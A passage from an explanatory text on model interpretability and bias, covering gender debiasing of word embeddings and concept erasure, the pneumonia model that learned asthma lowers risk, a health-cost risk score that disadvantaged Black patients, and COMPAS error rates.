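A neutralized word has a dot product of zero with $g$, so its similarity to each word in the pair is $\vec{w} \cdot \nu$. In the original embedding, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and after both steps it is equally close to both.

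Equalizing also loses some real distinctions. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" can't, and the new vectors no longer reflect this. A softer version tries to preserve the original similarities, but it was less effective at removing stereotypes.

### How well it did on its own tests

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their search for "she" and "he" analogies after hard debiasing. Crowd workers judged 6% of the pairs stereotyped, down from 19% before. The number of gender-appropriate pairs stayed about the same. On three standard tests of embedding quality, no score fell by more than 0.4 points out of 100.

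The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks. The search scores a pair of words by how well their difference lines up with "she" minus "he". After the method equalizes "she" and "he", their difference lies exactly along $g$, while the difference between two neutralized words has no component along $g$. Any pair of neutralized words therefore scores zero, however stereotyped it is. DirectBias has the same problem, because it averages components that the method has already set to zero.

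### Indirect bias

Gender can also affect how close two neutral words are to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. They estimated how much of a similarity comes from gender by checking how much of it disappears when the gender components do:

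$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{\vec{w} \cdot \vec{v} - \dfrac{\vec{w}_\perp \cdot \vec{v}_\perp}{\|\vec{w}_\perp\|\,\|\vec{v}_\perp\|}}{\vec{w} \cdot \vec{v}}$$

Here $\vec{w}_\perp$ is the vector for $w$ without its gender component. For "receptionist" and "softball", $\beta$ is 67%, so removing the gender direction eliminates about two-thirds of their similarity. $\beta$ is 35% for "waitress" and "softball" and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball". The last value is desirable because pitchers do play softball.

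After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations furthest towards "softball". The researchers considered this promising but noted that they couldn't measure how much of the indirect effect they had removed, because nobody knows its true size.

A small example shows what $\beta$ can miss. Take an embedding with three dimensions, the first of which is gender, and two words that both lean female:

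- $w = (0.6,\; 0.8,\; 0)$
- $v = (0.6,\; 0.48,\; 0.64)$

Their similarity is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.48 + 0 \times 0.64 = 0.744$. Neutralizing turns $w$ into $(0, 1, 0)$ and $v$ into $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which have a similarity of 0.6. So $\beta$ is $(0.744 - 0.6)/0.744$, or about 19%. If you recalculated $\beta$ with the new vectors, you'd get zero because they have no gender component left to remove, even though the words are still close neighbours.

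A male-leaning word, $u = (-0.6, -0.8, 0)$, becomes $(0, -1, 0)$ after neutralizing, which has a similarity of −1 with $w$ and −0.6 with $v$. The two female-leaning words are still close to each other and the male-leaning word is still far from both, because the second dimension happened to separate them in the same way as gender. A real embedding has hundreds of other dimensions where this can happen.

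### The words still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked whether this happens. They set aside the words that are gendered by definition, labelled the rest as male- or female-leaning according to the original embedding, and tried to recover those labels from the hard-debiased vectors.

For one test, they had an algorithm sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters without seeing the labels. For another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also compared each word's original lean with the share of male- or female-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

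They ran the same tests on an embedding that Zhao and colleagues designed in 2018. Its training procedure pushes gender information into the last number of each word's vector, so that users can drop that number.

| Test | Hard debiasing: before | Hard debiasing: after | Ordinary GloVe | Zhao's version, last number dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
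| Classifier accuracy on held-out words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of original lean with neighbours' lean | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Zhao's result matters to the case for readable models because the method was designed to put gender where a person could find and remove it. The last number in each word vector held gender information, but so did the others, and a classifier could still label 96.5% of the held-out words correctly without the last number.

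Debiasing changes so little because deleting one shared direction leaves most of the relations between words unchanged. The similarity between two words is the product of their gender components plus the contribution from the other 299 dimensions. The average occupation in the Google News embedding had a gender component of about 0.08, so $g$ contributes only about $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$ to the cosine similarity of two typical occupations that lean the same way. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

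Some of this clustering is reasonable. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related in meaning as well as by stereotype. The clustering and classifier tests also covered only the most strongly gendered words. Still, Gonen and Goldberg argue that the remaining associations are more worrying than the analogies, which they call "party tricks". A program trained on a company's past hiring decisions could learn to favour a few male-leaning words and extend that preference to similar words, even though none has a gender component. The projection onto $g$ was a good measure of the stereotype, but setting it to zero mostly removed that measure and left many of the associations between words in place.

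Changing the text doesn't easily solve the problem either. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) randomly swapped the words in 75 gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", in Wikipedia's text before training an embedding on it. This did not eliminate the bias, and they attribute the remaining bias to the many implicit signs of gender in the text. First names are one such sign. A direction they calculated from ten common women's names and ten common men's names had a cosine of 0.81 with the direction from gendered word pairs.

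### Erasing whatever a linear classifier can find

A program might find ways an embedding encodes gender that people miss. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones. They deleted the direction it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. By the end, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

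The learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. A linear classifier got 54.4% of words right after the researchers removed ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after they removed the differences within Bolukbasi's ten word pairs. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still got 85.0% after all 35 rounds. The correlation between an occupation's original lean and its neighbours' lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

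Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got similar protection against linear classifiers by deleting a single direction instead of running 35 rounds. The direction they deleted was the one between the average male-leaning and female-leaning vectors. This also changed the words' neighbours less than the 35 rounds did.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than ignoring the vectors and giving everyone the same prediction if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. Part of the reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector also get the same average score. For two groups, deleting one direction is enough to make the averages equal, so the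 ten hand-picked directions in Ravfogel's comparison must have failed because they missed the right one.

Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

The method first subtracts the overall average $\mu$ from the original vector $x$. Then $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with gender, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Finally, the method subtracts the result from $x$.

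Two groups of words can have equal averages and still be told apart, though. Suppose half the female-leaning words were at −1 on some line, the other half at +1, and all the male-leaning words at 0. Both groups would average zero, but you could separate them perfectly by checking each word's distance from zero.

### What erasure leaves within each group

Even a linear classifier can sometimes bring the bias back. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to Google's language model BERT and used its vectors to predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

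A likely explanation is that LEACE makes the average vector the same for women and men overall, but not for female and male nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender could be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among the nurses' vectors alone. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is often unavoidable. If profession and gender are associated, the averages can't match both overall and within each profession unless the vectors lose their linear information about profession.

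To see why, imagine 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and 100 men with the numbers reversed. Give every nurse a score of 1 and every surgeon 0. The women average 0.8 and the men 0.2. To equalize these averages while keeping nurses one point above surgeons within each sex, you have to add 0.6 to every man's score. Male nurses now score 1.6 and female nurses score 1, so the correction has made it possible to tell a nurse's sex from the score.

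He and colleagues tested LEACE on image models. They erased one attribute at a time from vectors for photographs of faces, then tried to recover it. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. On new photographs, small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903, where 1 is perfect. In a test on chest X-rays, they erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes are associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870.

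Nonlinear information can also be erased, but this is harder to guarantee. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every possible classifier without damaging the rest of the data, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In experiments, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) came close to removing gender from GloVe vectors, and removed more of it when it kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the usual choice as between "provable but incomplete" linear methods and stronger ones without a firm theoretical basis. It proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about the data.

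### Whether the embedding measures predict harm

A vector can reveal gender without causing anyone to be treated unfairly, so it matters whether changing an embedding affects the programs that use it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues increased or reduced the bias in embeddings by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the word vectors. They used these embeddings to build hate-speech detectors and coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to. Then they compared the embeddings' scores on Caliskan's association test with gaps in how well the programs worked for different groups.

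They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest was a moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec. Hate-speech detection was erratic even before they changed any embeddings. The detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women with one type of embedding, but 4 points lower with another type trained on the same kind of text.

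The researchers didn't test removal of the gender direction in these experiments. Citing Gonen and Goldberg, they expected it to improve the association score without changing the programs' behaviour, and chose methods that also move the clusters of words. Their results are therefore a reason to doubt the association test as a measure of progress, but they don't directly show how hard debiasing affects an application.

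Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the association tests and the coreference tests had been measuring different stereotypes. The association tests were about subjects such as maths and art, while the coreference sentences were about jobs, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and took the words for the association test from the coreference data. The correlation between the association scores and coreference bias rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, matching the words made little difference, and the correlations stayed weak.

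The association test can therefore be informative if it uses the right words for the application, but a good score doesn't mean the application is fair. When the matched test gave a score of zero, the coreference systems' accuracy still differed by about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between sentences that fit job stereotypes and sentences that reversed them.

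## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a program trained on hospital records produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues, who went looking for gender in word embeddings, the researchers weren't looking for this pattern, which Lipton described. They noticed it because they could read the program's rules, and it persuaded them not to use a more accurate neural network that they couldn't read. The case has become a standard argument for interpretable models in medicine. Much of that argument holds up, but the evidence about the neural network is indirect, and equally accurate interpretable models can show different patterns in the same data.

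### Choosing which patients to send home

Many people with pneumonia can recover at home with antibiotics, at a small fraction of the cost of a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) tested eight methods for predicting which patients were at low enough risk for doctors to send them home, using the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. The methods included a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which gives each input variable a weight and adds up the results. Each model selected patients it predicted would survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. Over the range they examined, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

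The gap looked bigger on a second set of records, from 2,287 patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared models that predicted whether a patient would die, suffer a severe complication or need intensive care for certain emergencies. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

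The team probably gave up much less accuracy by choosing a readable model than later accounts suggest when they quote 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when the researchers trained it on 1,200 patients instead of the full 1,601, and they suspected that their way of selecting variables had hurt it. The rule learner scored 0.85, which was not significantly different from the network's score.

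### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One program generated a large set of plausible rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose a subset of them, counting a death among patients labeled low risk as up to 80 times worse than a false alarm. A weighted vote settled conflicting predictions, with stronger rules counting for more. When a death counted as 30 times worse, the rules marked 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those had died, which was about the 1% death rate the doctors on the project considered acceptable.

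Rich Caruana, who trained the neural networks, has described the asthma rule several times. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) says that the rule appeared one night and the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and may seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

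The explanation is plausible, but it was the doctors' judgement, and the published accounts don't describe anyone checking it against treatment records. The same pattern later appeared in the larger dataset, where every patient had been in hospital. Admission alone can't explain the pattern there, so it must have another cause, such as earlier arrival or more intensive care.

Sending these patients home would have taken away the care that made their risk low. In their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, which is not true of these patients. The ideal test of this assumption would be to send patients home or to hospital at random, but the researchers said that would be unethical.

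An ordinary test score depends on the same assumption. In the 2005 study, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors actually sent 280 home, and five of those did (1.8%), so the network looked at least as safe as the doctors. But 132 of the 394 patients the network would have sent home had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

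### Why the team shelved the network

The team could probably have fixed the asthma problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists possible repairs, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma variable. But the team worried that the network had other problems they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, so the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The network for the larger dataset had about 600 weights, and no single weight gave the effect of pregnancy or asthma.

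So the team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could fix this by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) describes a much simpler tool, built from the same 14,199 records, that sorts patients into five risk classes. Its developers checked it on 38,039 other inpatients.

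The asthma rule was harder to spot in the rule learner's output than the story suggests. The rule sets for the larger dataset contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule, so the story rests on later accounts by people who were involved.

### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, a type of model that Hastie and Tibshirani had introduced in the 1980s. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it has this form:

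$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk. Each curve $f_j$ shows how much one input variable, such as age, raises or lowers the log-odds. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of variables, and people can view it as a heat map. A standard additive model has no pair terms. Logistic regression also has none, and it makes every $f_j$ a straight line, so it handles body temperature badly because both low and high values are dangerous.

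Statisticians usually fit the curves with splines, which are smooth by design. Caruana's group builds them from small decision trees:

1. A tree that can use only one variable, say age, divides the patients into a few ranges and adjusts the prediction in each range to reduce the error.
2. Another tree does the same with the next variable, working on the error that is left.
3. The procedure cycles through all the variables many times, and then adds up all the age trees to make one stepped curve for age, and so on for the others.
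4. It freezes these curves, searches for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error, and adds the most useful pairs.

The researchers fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and drew error bars from the variation between resamples. Their pneumonia model had 46 single-variable curves and terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables. In one of these pairs, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer couldn't have represented.

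The age curve is at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at around 70 and rises to 0.35 at 86. Ignoring the pair terms, an 86-year-old therefore scores 0.62 higher than an otherwise identical 40-year-old. Adding 0.62 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of dying by $e^{0.62}$, or about 1.9.

The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. The researchers wondered whether retirement might explain the first jump and whether doctors treat people over 85 differently, but they couldn't rule out quirks of the model. They attributed the drop to the small number of patients that old.

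### How accurate it was

The data had 46 input variables, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) had died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to one hospital within 30 days of leaving. Random forests and LogitBoost, the two opaque methods in the table, each combine many decision trees.

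| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana says that the new model was as accurate as the best ones from the 1990s. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) repeated the pneumonia comparison with five random splits of the data and got a similar result. Their additive model built from trees scored 0.853, and the two opaque methods they tried scored 0.848 and 0.845. On one set of intensive-care records, however, random forests scored 0.860 and the additive model 0.834.

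### What the curves showed

The asthma pattern appeared again, as a negative score. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more aggressively, and said that someone should investigate before anyone used the model.

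Other curves exposed problems with the records. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because the database used zero when nobody had taken the measurement or the result was assumed to be normal. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and its curve was high at both ends and flat in the middle. The researchers investigated and found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. If a hospital entered a patient's actual heart rate of 80, the model would be predicting from a value that never occurred in training. The test score would not reveal this problem, because the test records used the same coding.

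Caruana and colleagues describe this as a surprising discovery, but a footnote in the 1997 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, had already explained that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. The curve was useful because it drew attention to a fact that people had missed or forgotten.

A curve can also mislead if its label is wrong. The 2015 paper has "history of chest pain" where the 1997 paper lists "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain when breathing that is usually a symptom of the current illness. The 2015 paper also has diastolic blood pressure where the 1997 paper has systolic. It isn't clear which labels are right. If the older ones are, the chest-pain pattern can't be due to people with a past heart complaint already being in touch with doctors. The blood-pressure curve would also need a different reading, since systolic and diastolic pressure have different normal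 ranges.

### Editing the asthma term

Users can fix the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing its curve. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score.

In an example with made-up numbers, a patient has a total log-odds score of −2.0, of which asthma contributes −0.3. The formula $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ turns the total score into a probability.

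| Edit | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Delete the asthma term | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| Reverse its sign | −1.4 | 19.8% |

Editing the curves can be quite simple with software such as *GAM Changer* (2021), an interactive on-screen tool, but deciding what the new curve should be is harder. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthmatic patients like anyone else with the same readings, and the doctors thought their risk was higher than that. Reversing the term's sign raises the predicted risk, but there's no reason to expect the harm from untreated asthma to equal the benefit of treating it. The right number can't be estimated from the records, because they contain few or no asthmatic patients who went without prompt care.

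The edit would probably also make the test score slightly worse, and whoever makes it has to be willing to accept that. Asthmatic patients in the test data got the same good care as those in the training data, so the original model predicts their deaths better than the repaired one would. Caruana (2022) makes the general point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such patterns improves a model's score on the usual test.

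### Whether the network had learned it too

Nobody has reported finding the asthma pattern in the neural network. Caruana and colleagues say that if the rule learner had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", and in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure" that the network had. But a rule that considers only asthma could arise just because the asthmatic patients were younger, in which case a network that took age into account might not link asthma to lower risk. However, logistic regression and the additive model also adjust for other variables, and both still gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, so the network very likely did too.

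A behavioural audit could have quickly shown whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. The team could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" for the test patients and checked whether the network's predicted risk fell. But this wouldn't have helped with the team's larger worry, which was bad patterns that the rule learner had missed (Caruana, 2017, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*).

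The additive model later justified this worry by revealing the chest-pain pattern, and Caruana adds that heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. The rule learner was also readable, but the team had read its rules without finding either pattern. Reading one model shows only what that model learned, and another model trained on the same data may have learned more.

Caruana has also changed his mind about logistic regression, which the team considered safe and chose in the 1990s because people could read it. In the 2022 talk, he advises people in healthcare not to use it at all, because such models are "not accurate and they lie". He argues that a straight line can't represent a variable whose normal values are in the middle of its range, and that it sometimes even gets the direction of an effect wrong.

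### Right for an insurer, wrong for a hospital

An insurance company that wants to know how many of its customers will die of pneumonia should keep the asthma pattern, because customers with asthma will still get prompt treatment and die less often as a result. Caruana uses this example to argue that whether a model is right or wrong depends on what people use it for.

This limits what reading a model can achieve. The asthma curve would look the same in the insurer's model and the hospital's. A doctor who understood asthma but didn't know about the plan to send low-risk patients home might reasonably leave the curve unchanged.

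### When other variables carry the effect

The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the model's terms for these could capture part of the asthma pattern. In an invented, extreme case, asthma and wheezing always occur together and have a combined effect of −0.6. The model could assign −0.6 to asthma and 0 to wheezing, or −0.3 to each, and make the same predictions. Deleting the asthma term would remove the whole effect in the first version but only half of it in the second.

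Removing the asthma variable before training would be worse, because the model would then assign the full −0.6 to wheezing. Caruana therefore recommends leaving troublesome variables in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing it afterwards. He gives the same advice about race and gender. The advice is sensible, but it works fully only if training happens to put the whole effect on the edited variable. Anyone who deletes the asthma term should also check the curves for related conditions.

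Pair terms create a similar problem. Part of a variable's effect can sit in a pair term instead of the variable's own curve without changing any prediction, so, as Caruana points out, the same model can have different-looking curves. His group's method reduces this ambiguity by fitting the single-variable curves first, so the pair terms contain only what is left over.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

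Chang and colleagues found that the choice of fitting method can greatly change what a reader concludes from an additive model's curves. They trained several kinds of additive model on the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One showed no effect of race, while another, fitted with splines, showed a strong one. In the spline model, risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, while in another model length of stay made no difference.

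The model with no visible effect of race was a variant of the tree method. The standard version takes each variable in turn, so even a weak variable gets a share of the effect. The variant always picks the variable that reduces the error most, so it tends to rely on a few strong ones. If those are correlated with race, the model can capture the effect of race through them while the race curve stays flat. A reader who saw the flat curve might conclude that the model was fair.

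Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that spread effects over many variables, because these are more likely to show a bias. But spreading an effect out also makes it harder to delete, because removing one variable's curve removes less of it.

They also found that models relying on fewer variables can do worse on small groups. On census data about income, the variant's loss was 5% higher than the standard version's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Some groups in the reoffending data showed a similar pattern, but the largest difference there was among 31 Asian defendants, too few to rely on.

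In Chang and colleagues' intensive-care example, the tree-based model's predicted risk of death dropped suddenly when systolic blood pressure reached about 175, 200 and 225. They believe that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which would make the drops similar to the asthma pattern. The spline model smoothed out the drops, which they consider a weakness.

But they also ran an experiment that kept the real patients' measurements and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from known curves. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So the method itself can produce at least some of the sudden changes, even when no treatment threshold has affected the outcomes. The treatment explanation may still be right, but the curve alone doesn't establish it.

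They did the same with the pneumonia records, using five different kinds of known curve, and scored each method by its worst result. On a scale where the best method for a given set of curves gets 100 and the worst gets 0, the standard tree method scored 40 and splines scored 3.6. On the real pneumonia data, the two had almost identical AUCs, 0.853 and 0.852. Accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to whether the curves are right. Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based models are the most trustworthy, though one of them, Caruana, helped develop the standard tree method.

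### Reading larger models, and using them

A doctor could look through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the readmission model had 3,956 input variables and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients instead of the whole model, and showed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. For one patient, these were all drugs from the previous hospital stay, several of them for chemotherapy, which suggested a cancer that wasn't responding to treatment. This is a good way to understand a prediction, but it could easily miss a pattern like the asthma one, because a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk won't appear in a list of the terms that raise it most.

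Some dangers do not appear on any of a model's curves. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital where all patients with a certain heart disease receive aspirin every day. The hospital has no records of patients with the disease who went without aspirin, so no model trained on its records can estimate what would happen if it stopped giving them the drug.

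Caruana also said in the interview that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. His group and doctors look for these before a model goes into service. The doctors who use the model mostly don't look at the curves. He said many of them just want a red, yellow or green light, and would click for an explanation only if the model strongly disagreed with a decision they were about to make.

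## Risk scores for health care and for reoffending

Caruana's team shelved its pneumonia network before using it on any patients. Two other risk scores were already in wide use when outsiders found problems with them. One helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, and the other, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The health score predicted the wrong quantity, which someone reading the model could easily have missed. COMPAS may well be simple enough to read, but the company that sells it keeps the formula secret.

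### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

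Outsiders can usually see only a commercial algorithm's scores. This team also had the algorithm's inputs, the quantity it predicted, and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to produce a score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

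The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anemia.

The gap arose because the algorithm predicted medical costs, as a proxy for medical need. In the sense the researchers used, a score $R$ is unbiased for an outcome $Y$ if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

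$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same health care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the next year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

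Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport or getting time off work, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also contribute. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

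### Why reading the model could have missed it

If the manufacturer had published its score as a set of curves, like the pneumonia model's, a doctor would probably have seen that heart failure, kidney disease and high spending in the previous year raised the score. These effects make sense for predicting cost, and they seem to make sense for predicting need too. The asthma term in the pneumonia model had a surprising sign, but here every curve could slope in the expected direction and the ranking would still be unfair.

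An interpretable version of the algorithm would also have had no curve for race. It could reproduce the disparity without one because the previous year's procedures and spending already reflect who received less care. The algorithm did not overestimate Black patients' costs, as it would have if its inputs had not reflected this difference in care.

A careful reader could learn from the description of the target, without seeing any of the model's structure, that the score predicted total spending, and might have become suspicious. But the choice of target was not obviously wrong. Hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools, and a Society of Actuaries review evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A comparison with medical records was needed to show how much the choice mattered. As with the asthma pattern, an insurer could reasonably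 use the same score unchanged.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time and left out race, so only the target differed. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
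|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. It also lowered the group's share of spending by about a quarter, which matters if the program's purpose is to save money.

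The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. It replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's race and actual health, so the figure measures the size of the disparity and doesn't predict the effect of changing the prediction target.

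Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method. Unlike the people trying to remove gender from word embeddings, the team didn't have to find and erase anything inside the model.

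### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using 137 items from the defendant's answers or criminal record. Its developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, where courts use them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters matched the scores to criminal records. They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years.

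| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Of those who reoffended, scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Of those who scored medium or high, reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

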